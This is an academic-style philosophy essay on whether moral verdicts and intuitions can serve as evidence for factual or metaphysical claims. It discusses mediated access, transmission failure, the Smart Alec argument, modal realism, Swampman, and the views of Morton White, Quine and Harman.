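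Basl and Coons then change the example so that the father makes no inference. He may never have thought about moral principles, or may have thought about them a great deal and rejected them all. He hears the children, or remembers saying that he would feed them by ten, and immediately judges that he should get up. Basl and Coons think his judgement has at least some support, because it responds to the right things. They disagree with Barber, who thinks allowing verdicts this kind of support would turn them into evidence about the world.

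Basl and Coons argue that the father still learns nothing about bombs. He may not have derived his judgement from any list of facts, but it responds to the situation he thinks he is in. If he said that it had nothing to do with children, promises, the time or even being in bed, we could hardly make sense of it. So we can still ask whether his picture of the situation excludes a bomb. If it does, it already contains the conclusion that there is no bomb. If it does not, he is entitled, on his own view, to judge only that he should get up provided that there is no bomb. Basl and Coons acknowledge that the answer may vary with whether we count only what seemed true to him at the time or also whatever he would have accepted if asked, but on either reading his moral judgement is not what rules out a bomb.

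### Mediated access

Basl and Coons explain this with a principle they call mediated access. When the truth of a moral claim depends on some fact, grounds for the claim give us reason to believe the fact only if they would do so without the claim. For example, the children's cries give the father grounds for thinking that he should make breakfast, and whether he should depends on their being hungry. He may conclude that they are hungry, but only because crying is a sign of hunger in any case. The same reasoning doesn't let him conclude that there is no bomb, because crying is not a sign of that.

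The principle applies to more facts than the ones that make an act right. The children's hunger is part of what makes it right for the father to get up. The absence of a bomb is not, but his verdict would be false if there were one, so the principle applies to that fact too. Basl and Coons accept that he may know both that he should get up and that there is no bomb. They deny only that he can learn the second from the first.

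They mostly assume the principle of mediated access rather than argue for it, and they admit this. They think the fish and bomb arguments strike us as ridiculous because we already accept the principle, so they can use it to explain our reaction without proving it. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why people reject these arguments, but it does not show that people are right to reject them. Somebody who thought that moral judgements could be evidence about the world would still need a reason to accept the principle.

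One consideration Basl and Coons offer in favour of mediated access is a comparison with beauty. Perhaps we see directly that a painting is beautiful, but nobody could see this without being sensitive to at least some of its colours, shapes or other ordinary features. This comparison shows only that we must have access to some of the facts on which a verdict depends, whereas mediated access applies to all of them, including facts we have not thought about.

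Someone standing beside a pond may "just see" that he must save a drowning child, but this does not give him separate evidence that there is no quicksand in the way, or that what he sees really is a child. He also has not acted yet. If he could detect directly that the rescue would be right, without relying on his beliefs about the situation, then future events that may never happen would have to explain what he detects now. This is a strong objection to the idea of a moral sense that works independently of the facts, at least when we are deciding what to do. It is weaker when we judge acts that people have already performed.

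Other philosophers have tried to prove the principle or something close to it. One starting point is what Zangwill, in *Moral Dependence and Natural Properties*, calls the Because Constraint: a bad act has some non-moral property that makes it bad, and anyone who judges it bad should believe that it has one. For instance, something Caligula did may have been bad because he took pleasure in causing pain for its own sake. But a person can believe that something made the act bad without knowing what, so the constraint alone does not establish where the grounds for the judgement must come from.

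Faraci (2015) offers a more useful test in *A Hard Look at Moral Perception*. Norm sees that Vera is angry when a bus cuts in front of their car. To find out whether he perceives her anger by telepathy or through her behaviour, we can imagine that she knew about the bus and is only acting. If he would still see her as angry, his perception must depend on her scowling and shouting. In another case, Sam comes across some children torturing a cat and sees that they are doing wrong. If the scene were harmless but looked just the same, he would presumably react the same way. His moral perception depends on how the non-moral facts appear to him, so it gives him no additional evidence that the torture is real.

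Faraci also concludes that Sam needs background knowledge about which facts make an act wrong. *Moral Perception without (Prior) Moral Knowledge* rejects that conclusion and argues that moral experiences can justify moral beliefs without such knowledge. This does not count against mediated access, because Sam could lack prior moral knowledge and still rely on what the scene looks like.

### Zebras and disguised mules

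The father's mistake is also possible in non-moral reasoning. Suppose you see a kettle boiling and infer that the liquid in it is at about 100°C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) points out that boiling supports this conclusion only if you know that the liquid is water and that you are not at the top of a high mountain, where water boils at a lower temperature. It would be silly to then infer from the water's temperature that you are not at the top of a high mountain.

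Philosophers call this transmission failure. The argument is valid and you may have good grounds for its premise, but those grounds do not support the conclusion, because they are good grounds only if you already have reason to accept the conclusion. In the standard example, a zoo visitor sees what look like zebras in a pen and reasons that they are zebras, and therefore not mules cleverly disguised as zebras. The conclusion follows, but disguised mules would look exactly the same, so what the visitor sees gives no reason to rule them out.

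The visitor may still know that the animals are not mules. Disguising mules would be expensive and easy to expose, and the zoo would gain little from it. This background knowledge justifies the visitor both in ruling out disguised mules and in believing that striped animals are zebras. Deducing "not disguised mules" from "zebras" gives the visitor no further reason to believe it. Similarly, the father knows there is no bomb under his bed because people hardly ever put bombs under beds, and he knew this before he considered whether to get up.

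The same argument can succeed if we change the grounds for its premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Crispin Wright about indistinguishable twins, Jessica and Jocelyn. If you think a girl is Jessica because she looks like Jessica, you cannot infer that she is not Jocelyn, since Jocelyn looks the same. You could infer it if you had seen the girl's passport, so the fault in the first case lies in the grounds for the premise, not in the form of the argument. Barber similarly argues that if God convincingly told you to go to the town, without giving a reason, you would then have evidence that the pizzeria was open.

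In *Ethical Evidence*, Diggin connects these examples with Bed Bomb. He accepts that the father gains no reason to believe there is no bomb, but he denies that this reveals anything special about ethics. Even if moral claims can be evidence for factual ones, we should expect some inferences from them to fail, just as some inferences from claims about zebras fail. To show that no moral claim can be evidence about the world, Barber, like Basl and Coons, would have to show that grounds for moral claims are always like the look of the animals and never like the passport. Diggin thinks they are sometimes like the passport, especially when we learn of a verdict from somebody else. He is right that the bomb and fish cases do not settle this, since Barber's own explanation began with a non-moral case, the pizzeria.

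Stating exactly when transmission fails is difficult. Diggin considers the principle that we gain nothing by inferring one claim from another unless our grounds for the two are at least partly independent. He accepts it for the sake of argument but suspects that it is too strong, and another of Wright's examples shows why. You learn that Jones has eaten a large risotto made with poisonous toadstools. You infer that he has absorbed a lethal dose, and from this that he will soon die. All your grounds for both conclusions come from the risotto, but the inference from the dose to the death is still good. Unlike in the zoo example, you did not need a reason to believe the final conclusion, that Jones will die, before concluding that he had absorbed the poison. Wright's own account allows for this difference, because it holds that transmission fails when the evidence supports the premise only with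 the help of background information that includes the conclusion.

Some philosophers deny that transmission fails, even in the zoo case. Tucker (2010), in *When Transmission Fails*, argues that competent deductions of this kind fail to transmit support only when they are circular in the stricter sense that the person has already used the conclusion as a premise. Your reasoning about the pizzeria is circular by this standard, since you go from "it is open" to "the trip is sensible" and back again. But a zoo visitor who has never thought about disguised mules has not used their absence as a premise, and the father who immediately judges that he should get up has not used the absence of a bomb as one. "Dogmatists" about perception, such as James Pryor, likewise hold that an experience can support a belief even if we have no prior reason to rule out an illusion. Someone who took the same view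 of moral impressions might say that the father's impression supports his verdict, and that he may then infer that there is no bomb.

We can use the likelihood ratio to answer this without deciding which belief needs support first. If a bomb had been hidden under the bed, the father would still have woken, heard the same children and had the same impression that he should get up. Since this impression was equally likely with or without a bomb, it cannot make the absence of a bomb more probable. Roger White has used probability in a similar way against dogmatism about perception, though some philosophers have defended dogmatism in reply.

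This gives a reason to accept mediated access in the bomb case, where Basl and Coons relied mostly on our finding the inference ridiculous. It also shows that, for there to be an exception, someone's moral impression would have to vary with a fact even when everything else they had noticed about the situation stayed the same.

### When a fact and a verdict collide

Vacchablogga describes someone who believes that we have a duty to help people in need if we can, but that he has no duty to give money away because there is no effective way to give it. When a friend shows him evidence of many effective ways to give, he replies that the evidence must be wrong, because otherwise he would have a duty to give. This reply is clearly flawed. Vacchablogga accepts something like the rule that whenever moral and factual beliefs conflict, we should revise the moral ones to fit the factual ones. Vacchablogga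 has also criticised such arguments without using this rule, but suspects that the criticism missed the root of the problem.

The rule is too strong. It would require us to give up moral beliefs for the sake of badly supported factual ones, and it would apply even when we had independent support for a verdict. A better rule is that when a verdict rests on a factual assumption, we should first decide how strongly to believe the assumption, using only the evidence that bears on it, and then adjust the verdict.

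When the shopper's friend produced a shipping record, for example, the shopper had to decide how much to trust it. That depends on how likely forced labour was before he saw it, and on how much more likely such a record is if prisoners picked the cotton than if they did not. His feeling that the shirt is fine to buy should play no part. Once he has decided how likely it is that prisoners picked the cotton, he can work out how confident to be that the purchase is fine.

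He could consistently keep the verdict and give up the bridging claim instead, and a good moral argument might justify doing so. Someone who learns that fish suffer severely may conclude, on reflection, that their pain matters less than human pain. But he would be wrong to give up the bridging claim just to save the verdict. If the verdict rested on the assumption that fish feel little pain, it has lost its support, and it is no better as evidence against the bridging claim than it was against the marine biologists.

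Barber distinguishes between evidence that outweighs a judgement and evidence that undermines it. A stick standing in water looks bent to someone who has never seen one there before. A physicist who explains refraction shows why it looks bent, and its appearance then no longer counts at all against its being straight, whereas stronger evidence that it is straight would only outweigh the appearance. When a new fact undermines a verdict, we usually need much less of an explanation. If there turns out to be a bomb under the bed, the father needs no explanation of why it seemed to him that he should get up, beyond being told that he was wrong about the bed. Barber takes this as a sign that verdicts about particular cases never have independent support. Basl and Coons can explain it just as well, because they think that even an immediate verdict is a response to the situation people take themselves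 to be in.

A verdict that has lost its support in this way can also regain it. Suppose you stay at home because you remember hearing that the pizzeria had closed, and then learn that whoever told you meant a different restaurant. The guidebook now supports the trip as well as it did before, so it is sensible to go.

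## Firm moral principles that seem to prove a fact

When the father who overslept judged that he should get up on a particular morning, he took the facts of that morning for granted. Some moral convictions don't seem to rely on facts in this way. Many people think that killing an innocent child is always wrong, and would think so whatever the facts turned out to be. If two such convictions together imply a fact, someone who infers that fact from them is not obviously reasoning in a circle.

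### Smart Alec

Basl and Coons imagine a student, "Smart Alec", who has just read some arguments for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that maximises utility, or produces the best overall balance of well-being and suffering. Alec isn't sure about the whole theory, but he can't see how it could be wrong to do what is impartially best for everyone. He has also always felt sure, just from thinking about the act itself, that killing an innocent child is wrong. He puts the two together:

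- It is never wrong to do what maximises utility.
- It is always wrong to kill an innocent child.
- So killing an innocent child never maximises utility.

Alec says moral reasoning is far more powerful than he had thought. His teacher reminds him of an example from an earlier class, with a time bomb, a rocket sled and a stadium full of children, in which everyone agreed that killing one child would maximise utility. Alec replies that he now realises such situations never occur.

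Barber's explanation of what is wrong with the fish argument does not cover this one, because it applies only to verdicts derived from factual assumptions. Alec derived neither of his principles that way. Each principle alone implies nothing about what happens. "It is always wrong to kill an innocent child" would be true even if there were no children. But if every act of one kind is wrong and no act of another kind is wrong, then no act can be of both kinds, and this is a claim about the world.

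Basl and Coons consider an apparent case of a single moral principle with factual consequences. Some philosophers have argued that utilitarianism by itself implies that the universe will end, presumably because in an endless universe total utility could be infinite whatever anyone did. Basl and Coons answer that this follows only if we add that some actual act is right or wrong. On a utilitarian view, we could know that only if we already had reason to think the universe will end.

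Basl and Coons reject the suggestion that Alec's argument goes wrong because his grounds for his two principles clash. On this diagnosis, if he judges acts by their consequences when he thinks about utility, he may have no right to rely on his horror at the killing of a child, which does not depend on consequences. Basl and Coons reply that people who are not committed utilitarians can still find it hard to see how doing the most good could be wrong. They also describe someone who believes in strict duties to be compassionate and not to lie, and who concludes that telling the truth never causes pain. This person does not switch between judging acts by their consequences and ignoring them, but the conclusion is just as silly as Alec's.

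### What follows if the principles hold come what may

Basl and Coons ask whether Alec thinks his principles are true however the facts turn out. He might say they are not, and that killing an innocent child is always wrong only because of what such killings are actually like. But he also thinks maximising utility is never wrong. The facts that make such killings wrong must therefore include the fact that they never maximise utility. By the principle of mediated access, he needs separate grounds for believing this fact.

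Alec would more naturally say that both principles hold in every possible situation. Whatever they entail then holds in every possible situation too, so he must conclude that killing an innocent child could never maximise utility, not just that it never does. Basl and Coons call this stronger conclusion MUST, and they argue that we know it is false. We can describe a situation in which killing one child would save a stadium full of others. It may never have happened, but we know that it could, just as we know that human beings might never have evolved. So at least one of Alec's principles does not hold in every possible situation.

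This shows why the teacher was right to bring up the stadium. To refute MUST, the example only has to be possible. Alec's reply that such things never happen would be relevant only if the teacher had claimed that the example had really happened.

Alec's original conclusion may still be true, since the reply doesn't show that anyone has ever maximised utility by killing an innocent child, or ever will. The reply also doesn't settle which principle he should give up. A utilitarian will say that killing a child would be permissible in the stadium case, and an opponent will say that it can be wrong to maximise utility. Basl and Coons concede that someone with very strange views about what is possible could keep both principles.

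### A ceiling on credence

We can make the same reply without claiming to know that MUST is false. If a playing card is lying face down, you cannot consistently be more confident that it is a diamond than that it is red, because every diamond is red. Similarly, Alec's two principles, taken as true whatever the facts are, entail MUST, so he cannot consistently be more confident that both are true than that MUST is true.

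Suppose Alec's credence in MUST is 0.02. His credence that both principles are true can then be at most 0.02. It must also be at least the amount by which the sum of his credences in the two principles exceeds 1. So if his credence in the principle about utility is 0.7, his credence in the principle about killing can be at most 0.32. Alec talks as if he were much more confident than this. If his credence in each principle were 0.9, his credence in both together would have to be at least 0.8, and so he would have to be at least 80 per cent confident that a case like the stadium is impossible.

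Alec may answer that his moral reflections have made MUST a little more likely. This could not happen if he were certain that MUST was false, since under Bayes' rule odds of zero stay at zero. But suppose he is not quite certain and raises his credence in MUST from 0.02 to 0.04. Basl and Coons doubt that we need to object, since he still thinks MUST is almost certainly false.

This concession is more significant than it looks. Suppose Alec thinks that if MUST is false, there is an even chance that killing an innocent child never actually maximises utility. When his credence in MUST was 0.02, his credence in that factual claim was 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.5), or 0.51. Now that his credence in MUST is 0.04, his credence in the factual claim is 0.04 + (0.96 × 0.5), or 0.52. Moral reflection has made him slightly more confident of a claim about the actual world. The credence ceiling shows only that moral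 convictions count for very little on such questions when we are already confident about what is possible, not that they count for nothing, as Barber thought.

### Deserved punishment and determinism

Alec's argument is a joke, but philosophers have discussed similar, serious arguments about the basic nature of reality. The philosopher Kristie Miller points out that there is little or no scientific evidence on many of these questions. We therefore cannot dismiss a moral argument about them just by saying that the scientific evidence is stronger.

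One such argument concerns determinism:

- Some people deserve punishment.
- If determinism is true, nobody deserves punishment.
- So determinism is false.

According to Vacchablogga, the British philosopher Derek Parfit considered this argument in an interview and doubted that any argument of this kind could work. Parfit (1995) reasoned instead from facts to morality. Many people had argued that determinism would make punishment undeserved and resentment and gratitude unjustified, and he thought that in this case our view of reality should affect our attitudes and actions. His later book *On What Matters*, as *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment* describes it, defends a form of determinism under which nobody deserves punishment.

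"Some people deserve punishment" is a claim about actual people, so its truth depends on facts about them. We think that a murderer deserves punishment partly because we think he did it and was not sleepwalking. Anyone who accepts the second premise must also believe that nothing determined him to do it. Whether anything did is the point in dispute, and a murder trial provides no evidence on it.

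We can make the argument more like Alec's by replacing the claim about actual people with the principle that anyone who knowingly kills a rival for money deserves punishment. If nobody can deserve punishment for a determined act, it follows that no such killing is determined. But if both principles hold whatever the facts are, nobody in a deterministic world could knowingly kill a rival for money. This is very hard to believe, because we can easily imagine someone in such a world planning the murder, carrying it out and collecting the money. Basl and Coons's reply therefore works here, and we have to reject one of the principles. Compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible for determined acts, will reject the principle that nobody can deserve punishment for them.

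### Drowning children in other worlds

The reply works less well against Mark Heller's argument against modal realism, the view that other possible worlds are real. David Lewis, who defended this view, held that these worlds are completely cut off from ours. On his account, "actual" works like "here", since the people in each world use it for their own world. He also held that nobody exists in two worlds, but that people have counterparts in other worlds who closely resemble them. If you could have rescued a drowning child but did not, you have a counterpart in a very similar world who did.

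Robert Adams asked in 1974 what could be wrong with bringing about evils that will occur in some other world anyway. Barber (2019) explains in *Is Metaphysics Immune to Moral Refutation?* that the problem is starkest for a utilitarian. If our only duty is to increase the total amount of real utility, and nothing we do can change that total, we have no duties.

We could try to avoid this by counting only actual utility, but utilitarians have always been suspicious of leaving anyone out. Jeremy Bentham said that animals matter morally if they can suffer, whether or not they can reason. Similarly, we might say that people in other worlds matter if they are real. Lewis replied that the problem arises only for an especially pure kind of utilitarian, who thinks we have duties even to people we cannot help.

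Heller tries to show that distance is not the issue. In an example quoted by Cresswell (2005) in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, Roz can easily row out and save a drowning child on Earth, while Lisa can save another on the distant planet Faarov. An electron in Roz's brain is paired with one in Lisa's so that, by a law of nature, exactly one of the two women will choose to rescue a child. Whatever Roz does, one child will live and one will drown. Heller thinks Roz may then have no clear obligation to save the child in front of her. He argues that modal realism puts all of us in her position. Since we obviously ought to save drowning children, he concludes that modal realism is false.

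The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö accepts the same bridging claim but draws the opposite conclusion. In a passage that Barber quotes from *The moral import of modal realism* (1987), Tännsjö writes that a utilitarian who accepts modal realism should conclude that "morally speaking, anything goes". He finds this unexpected but sees no reason to give up either view, because he thinks we should not decide in advance how many acts morality forbids, and it might forbid none. Barber complains that neither philosopher gives much of an argument for his choice. Heller relies on how obvious the duty to rescue is, without explaining why we should not revise our moral views instead, and Tännsjö assumes that a moral conviction cannot threaten modal realism.

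Basl and Coons's reply does not settle this dispute. They could answer Alec because his principles made a contingent matter, one that could have gone either way, necessary. But Lewis held that the nature of the whole collection of worlds is not contingent, so modal realism is either necessarily true or necessarily false. Heller can therefore hold his premises whatever the facts turn out to be and conclude that modal realism is necessarily false, without denying anything we know to be contingent. The credence ceiling is not a problem for him either, because someone who already has credence 0.95 that modal realism is false can have credence of up to 0.95 in his premises taken together.

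Pruss (2021) argues that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, preventing an evil only changes which of the many universes we find ourselves in. He concludes that we would lose at least half of ethics and keep at most the duties that do not depend on consequences. Someone could reason as Heller does and infer that the interpretation is false. But even if it is false, it surely could have been true, so anyone who held the moral premises whatever the facts turned out to be would have to deny a real possibility. Basl and Coons's reply works against this argument but not against Heller's.

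Cresswell resists Heller in another way, by rejecting the bridging claim. He suggests that you ought to save a child if, among the worlds open to you, one in which you save her is better than any in which you don't. People can accept this whether or not they think other worlds are real. On Lewis's theory, "if I don't save her, my counterpart will" means only that I could have saved her, which makes it worse to walk past. Cresswell thinks that Heller reaches his conclusion by treating other worlds as remote parts of our own, like Faarov, and that this already assumes that modal realism is false. His reply depends on whether Lewis can distinguish other worlds from remote parts of the actual one, which Cresswell admits may be difficult.

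Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, also denies that modal realism would make our acts pointless. In Newcomb's Problem, a reliable predictor has already put money in a box or left it empty, based on a prediction of your choice. Your choice is evidence about what is in the box but cannot change it, and Lewis thought you should consider only what your choice can bring about. Hill argues that your acts are likewise evidence about what your counterparts do but cannot change it. If Lewis was right about the box, saving the child makes a difference, even though it shows that a counterpart lets a child drown.

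### Does the verdict depend on the theory?

Even if we grant Heller the bridging claim, his example of Roz creates a problem for him. He thinks that Roz's duty to save one child may disappear if another child will drown as a result. So he believes that anyone who can easily save a drowning child must do so, but only on the condition that the rescue isn't matched by a death elsewhere. According to him, modal realism implies that every rescue is matched by such a death. His confidence that we ought to rescue children in the actual world therefore depends on his confidence that modal realism is false.

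This is Vacchablogga's dilemma again, since Heller cannot defend both the duty to rescue and the bridging claim. He defends the bridging claim by assuming that our duties depend only on how we leave reality as a whole. But he defends the duty by calling it obvious, without considering reality as a whole. By his own standards, anyone unsure about modal realism should be equally unsure about the duty.

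The same dilemma applies to an argument against panpsychism, the view that even the smallest physical things have some kind of experience. According to this argument, if electrons are sentient, we have a duty to look out for their welfare, but we have no such duty, so panpsychism is false. Vacchablogga observes that duties to electrons seem absurd to us because we already find it absurd that electrons have any welfare. The moral absurdity therefore gives us no further reason to reject panpsychism.

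Vacchablogga supports the dilemma with an argument that resembles Basl and Coons's. If we could know both moral premises without observation, we could also know the conclusion that way. But we need observation to find out what the world is like, so at least one premise must depend on it. Vacchablogga admits that this argument has a gap, because some philosophers think we can settle questions like modal realism without observation. Basl and Coons's reply also fails for modal realism, but for a different reason. Their reply concerns what could have been otherwise rather than how we find things out.

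The dilemma is less decisive than it first appears. We can see a magnet pick up a key without first settling what the key is made of. Similarly, even if a duty depends on modal realism, we may be able to know that we have the duty without first settling whether modal realism is true. To rule this out, Vacchablogga needs something like mediated access. Heller is in difficulty because he explains how his verdict depends on what happens elsewhere and offers no way of detecting the duty without knowing what happens there. Someone who thought that we could detect duties as directly as we see a key move would not have to accept the dilemma.

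### Would it be wrong to eat Swampman?

A third argument began with a student's question about lunch. It concerns teleosemantics, a theory David Papineau defends about how beliefs and desires can be about things. On this theory, what a mental state represents depends on its biological function, which depends on a history of natural selection. For example, a signal from a frog's eye to its brain means roughly "insect there" because the system that reacts to the signal evolved to catch insects.

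Critics raise the case of Swampman, an exact copy of a human being formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. He would talk and act like anyone else, but he has no evolutionary history, so the theory seems to imply that he has no beliefs or desires. For years Papineau replied that a good scientific theory may overrule our intuitions about odd cases. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, he recalls that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, then asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swampman. Papineau thought this would clearly be wrong, and the objection made him stop and think.

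His first idea was that Swampman might be conscious even without beliefs, and that consciousness alone would make killing him wrong. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. On this common view, killing someone is clearly wrong because they can make plans, form relationships and pursue projects, which nobody can do without beliefs and desires.

Eating Swampman surely seems wrong to us because we imagine him making plans and being afraid to die, so we already credit him with beliefs and desires. We can miss this assumption because the story tells us everything about his body and behaviour, which makes the verdict look as firm as Alec's principles. If we object because of this assumption, the moral intuition adds nothing to the intuition about his mind that Papineau had been willing to overrule. If we would object even if he had no beliefs or desires,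 the theory does not imply that eating him is permissible. Vacchablogga's dilemma works well here because, when we ask why we object, we find a belief about Swampman's mind.

Papineau kept the moral verdict and rejected the bridging claim. He thinks we care morally about whether something plays the role that beliefs play in guiding what people do, not about what produced it. Only states with an evolutionary history play that role in the actual world, but if something else played it in an imaginary world, we would care about that instead. He compares this to someone dying of thirst who finds a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Nobody would refuse to drink it, and this is no objection to the claim that water is H₂O.

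This answer treats the core of teleosemantics as a claim about the actual world only. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, defends the stronger claim that a history of selection is part of what representation really is, as being H₂O is part of what water is. On this view Swampman would be a fake representer. The stronger claim, like modal realism, is necessarily true if it is true, so Basl and Coons could not object that the Swampman argument turns something contingent into something necessary. Papineau could still say that it is wrong to eat a fake representer if it plays the same role as a real one.

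### Is metaphysics as immune as science?

Barber finds Papineau's alarm puzzling. If teleosemantics is a scientific theory, why should a moral objection to it matter? Marine biologists would not stop their work because someone argued against them from the premise that eating fish is permissible. Barber asks whether metaphysics, by which he means all of philosophy outside ethics, is immune to moral objections in the way science is.

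Metaphysical and scientific theories affect each other, so a moral argument for a metaphysical view can also support a scientific theory. Presentism is the view that only the present is real. Some philosophers say it conflicts with the theory of relativity, and Delmas Lewis rejects it because we could not hold people responsible for past acts if the past were unreal. If both are right, then people's responsibility for what they did shows that the past is real and presentism is false, which removes an objection to relativity. Barber thinks something has gone badly wrong if a belief about blame can support a theory in physics.

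But some metaphysical theories are clearly open to moral objections. John Locke proposed that a person today is the same person as someone in the past if the present person remembers what the earlier one did. He said he wanted to know whom we may justly punish, so he could not dismiss moral objections if his theory assigned blame absurdly. Barber calls such theories "forensic" and compares them with judgements about noise. A meter can measure sound level, which is a matter of air pressure, but whether a sound is noise depends partly on whether anyone has reason to mind it. For example, a neighbour's radio may be maddening at the same decibel level as a soothing distant train.

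It can be hard to tell which kind of theory we have. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued, without relying on moral considerations, that a person's mind can extend beyond the skull. Others noticed that if the mind extends into a phone or computer, deleting someone's files begins to look like a partial murder. Barber describes four ways to respond when a forensic theory has an implausible moral consequence like this. We can accept the consequence, decide that the theory does not have it, revise the theory because it has a poor basis in science, or revise it because it fits badly with basic moral principles. We do not count the moral consequence as evidence against the science behind the theory in any of these cases.

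Barber argues that whether moral judgements can count against a theory depends on what the theory is for. If its main purpose is to contribute to science, moral judgements cannot refute it. If its purpose is partly to connect scientific facts with decisions about what to do, they can count against it. This explains why Heller and Tännsjö could disagree so completely, but it does not settle which of them is right. Barber includes possibility and meaning among the concepts that may have a forensic side, which would leave both modal realism and teleosemantics open to moral objections.

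The exception is less help than it seems to anyone who wants to learn facts from moral judgements. When we reject Locke's theory because it blames the wrong people, we learn that memory is not what matters for blame, but we learn nothing new about what anyone remembers. Similarly, we may stop calling the distant train noisy without learning anything about the air pressure. Heller wants to show that other worlds do not exist. But if Lewis's worlds made nonsense of our duties, that might be a good reason to use "possible" differently when we think about what to do, but it would not be a reason to think that the worlds do not exist.

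## Moral intuition as a separate source of evidence

Heller could not detect the duty to rescue a drowning child without first knowing what happens in other worlds. The father who overslept had a similar problem, because he would have felt that he should get up whether or not there was a bomb under his bed. Suppose instead that cotton picked by forced labourers gave off a foul smell, and that the shopper could smell it even when he firmly believed that paid workers had picked it. He could then learn something about who picked the cotton by sniffing the shirt.

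Barber imagines a world in which we literally smell the moral facts, and calls the smell a "Nietzschean whiff", after a passage in which Nietzsche complains of having to smell a failed soul. Barber thinks scientists in such a world could reasonably use moral evidence.

The smell would be useful because it would vary with the facts about the cotton, whatever the shopper believed. His moral reaction would be evidence about the cotton only if it also varied with those facts, independently of his beliefs.

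### Morton White and the recalcitrant feeling

The American philosopher Morton White made the most ambitious case for treating moral feelings as evidence. He built on the holism of W. V. Quine, his colleague at Harvard, who argued that we test our beliefs against experience in groups, not one at a time. If a chemist expects litmus paper to turn red and it looks green, she must change something. She can doubt her earlier beliefs about the liquid, dismiss the green appearance, or even give up a logical law she used to make the prediction.

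White thought that experience includes moral feelings as well as sensations. He describes the moralist as organising a "flux composed of both sensory experiences and feelings of moral obligation" (quoted in *A Philosophy of Culture*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). A feeling that conflicts with our beliefs can therefore give us a reason to revise them, as the green litmus paper does.

Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White’s Moral Pragmatism*, sets out White's main example, which concerns a woman who has had an abortion:

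- Anyone who takes a human being's life does something that ought not to be done.
- The mother took the life of a fetus in her womb.
- Every living fetus in the womb of a human being is a human being.
- So the mother took the life of a human being.
- So the mother did something that ought not to be done.

Suppose the mother feels she has done nothing wrong. She can restore consistency by giving up the moral principle in the first premise, one of the two descriptive premises, or the logic that leads from the premises to the conclusion. White compares the chemist's right to revise her logic with "the right to alter one's description of an act" in response to a moral assessment of it.

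White thought that moral feelings can be mistaken. We can dismiss a feeling when we have stronger reasons to keep the conclusion it conflicts with, just as we can dismiss the appearance of the litmus paper. Pihlström (2011), in *Morton White's Philosophy of Culture*, reports that on White's view we may deny a descriptive statement to save a moral principle, but that such situations are rare.

The mother's reasoning has the same form as the shopper's, except that it starts from a feeling rather than a verdict. She is most likely to reject the premise that every fetus is a human being, which may not be plainly factual. If "human being" means a living organism of the human species, the premise is a biological claim, and her feeling has no bearing on it. If it means a being with the same claim to life as an adult, two people could agree about every stage of fetal development and still disagree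 about the premise. If she rejected it in this sense, she would change her view of the fetus's moral status without learning anything new about its characteristics.

We can test White's view on a plainly factual premise. Suppose a woman took a pill that ends early pregnancies, without knowing whether she was pregnant. She accepts that it would have been wrong to end a pregnancy, but she feels that she did nothing wrong. It would be absurd for her to conclude that she was probably not pregnant. Unless the pregnancy affected her feelings, she would have felt the same either way. White is right that logic allows her to revise any of her beliefs, but he has not shown that her feeling is evidence that she was not pregnant.

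### Quine's observation sentences

Quine doubted that moral feelings could play the part that observation plays in science. In a 1978 essay he wrote of the "methodological infirmity" of ethics. Alican (2021) explains in *Quine on Ethics* that Quine thought we can test a scientific prediction against the independent course of nature, but can judge an act only by our own moral standards.

His reply to White relies on what he called observation sentences, such as "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit". Speakers of a language agree with such a sentence when they see, hear or feel the right things, and they rarely need information that other witnesses lack. Scientists with rival theories can therefore use observation sentences to settle disputes.

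Quine then considered the sentence "That's outrageous". He granted that everyone might agree to it on seeing someone beat a disabled person or steal a wreath. But people also apply it to acts they can judge only with information that other witnesses may not have. If we see a man ride away on a bicycle, for example, we can't tell whether this is outrageous unless we know whose bicycle it is. Quine therefore concluded that "That's outrageous" is not an observation sentence.

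White answered that being observational is a matter of degree, as Quine himself admitted. If we require most speakers to agree, rather than all, "That's outrageous" counts as observational in the clear cases. Scientific observation can also depend on special information, as when a scientist says "That's green" because an instrument shows a wavelength that would mean nothing to most people. And we sometimes withdraw a report such as "This looks red" because of our other beliefs. But White conceded that his "feeling sentences" often depend on accepting other statements, while Quine's observation sentences usually do not.

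Sinclair thinks White is partly right. In his later work Quine accepted that all observation sentences depend to some extent on theory, so he could not exclude moral ones for that reason alone. The question is then whether any moral sentence is "highly observational", meaning that background beliefs rarely affect its use and that a child could largely learn it just from seeing or hearing the right things. Sinclair doubts that "That's outrageous" meets this standard, or that a more specific sentence about the cruelty of torturing a disabled person does much better. But he thinks "That's bad" may meet it, since children learn to say it with their parents' help, much as they learn "It's raining".

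Sinclair does not extend this defence to feelings of obligation. On White's own account, moral principles link what we see to what we feel, so the feelings depend heavily on our other beliefs. Sinclair concludes that these feelings cannot be a foundation for ethics in the way observation is for science, but they can add some support to moral judgements that fit our other beliefs.

Alican objects that feelings are also not publicly accessible. This makes it harder to settle disputes between people, but a private feeling can still be evidence. Toothache is private, yet it is good evidence of a bad tooth. The dependence of feelings on other beliefs is a much more serious problem. If the shopper feels at ease about the shirt because he believes that paid workers picked the cotton, his ease cannot confirm that belief. Sinclair's defence of "That's bad" does not help him either. A child who says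 it on seeing someone kick a dog may have good grounds for thinking that kicking dogs is bad, but the child already knew about the kick from seeing it.

### Do moral facts explain moral reactions?

Gilbert Harman raised a different doubt about moral observation in *Ethics and observation*, the first chapter of a 1977 book. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." You turn a corner, see some young people pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately think that this is wrong. Harman accepts that both thoughts are observations in one sense, because neither you nor the physicist consciously reasoned to reach them.

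To explain why the physicist thought a proton went past, it is reasonable to assume that one really did. But we can explain why you thought burning the cat was wrong by assuming only that you saw it burning and have a certain moral outlook. Whether the act really was wrong seems irrelevant. Harman infers that your reaction is evidence about you and your moral outlook, but apparently not about moral facts.

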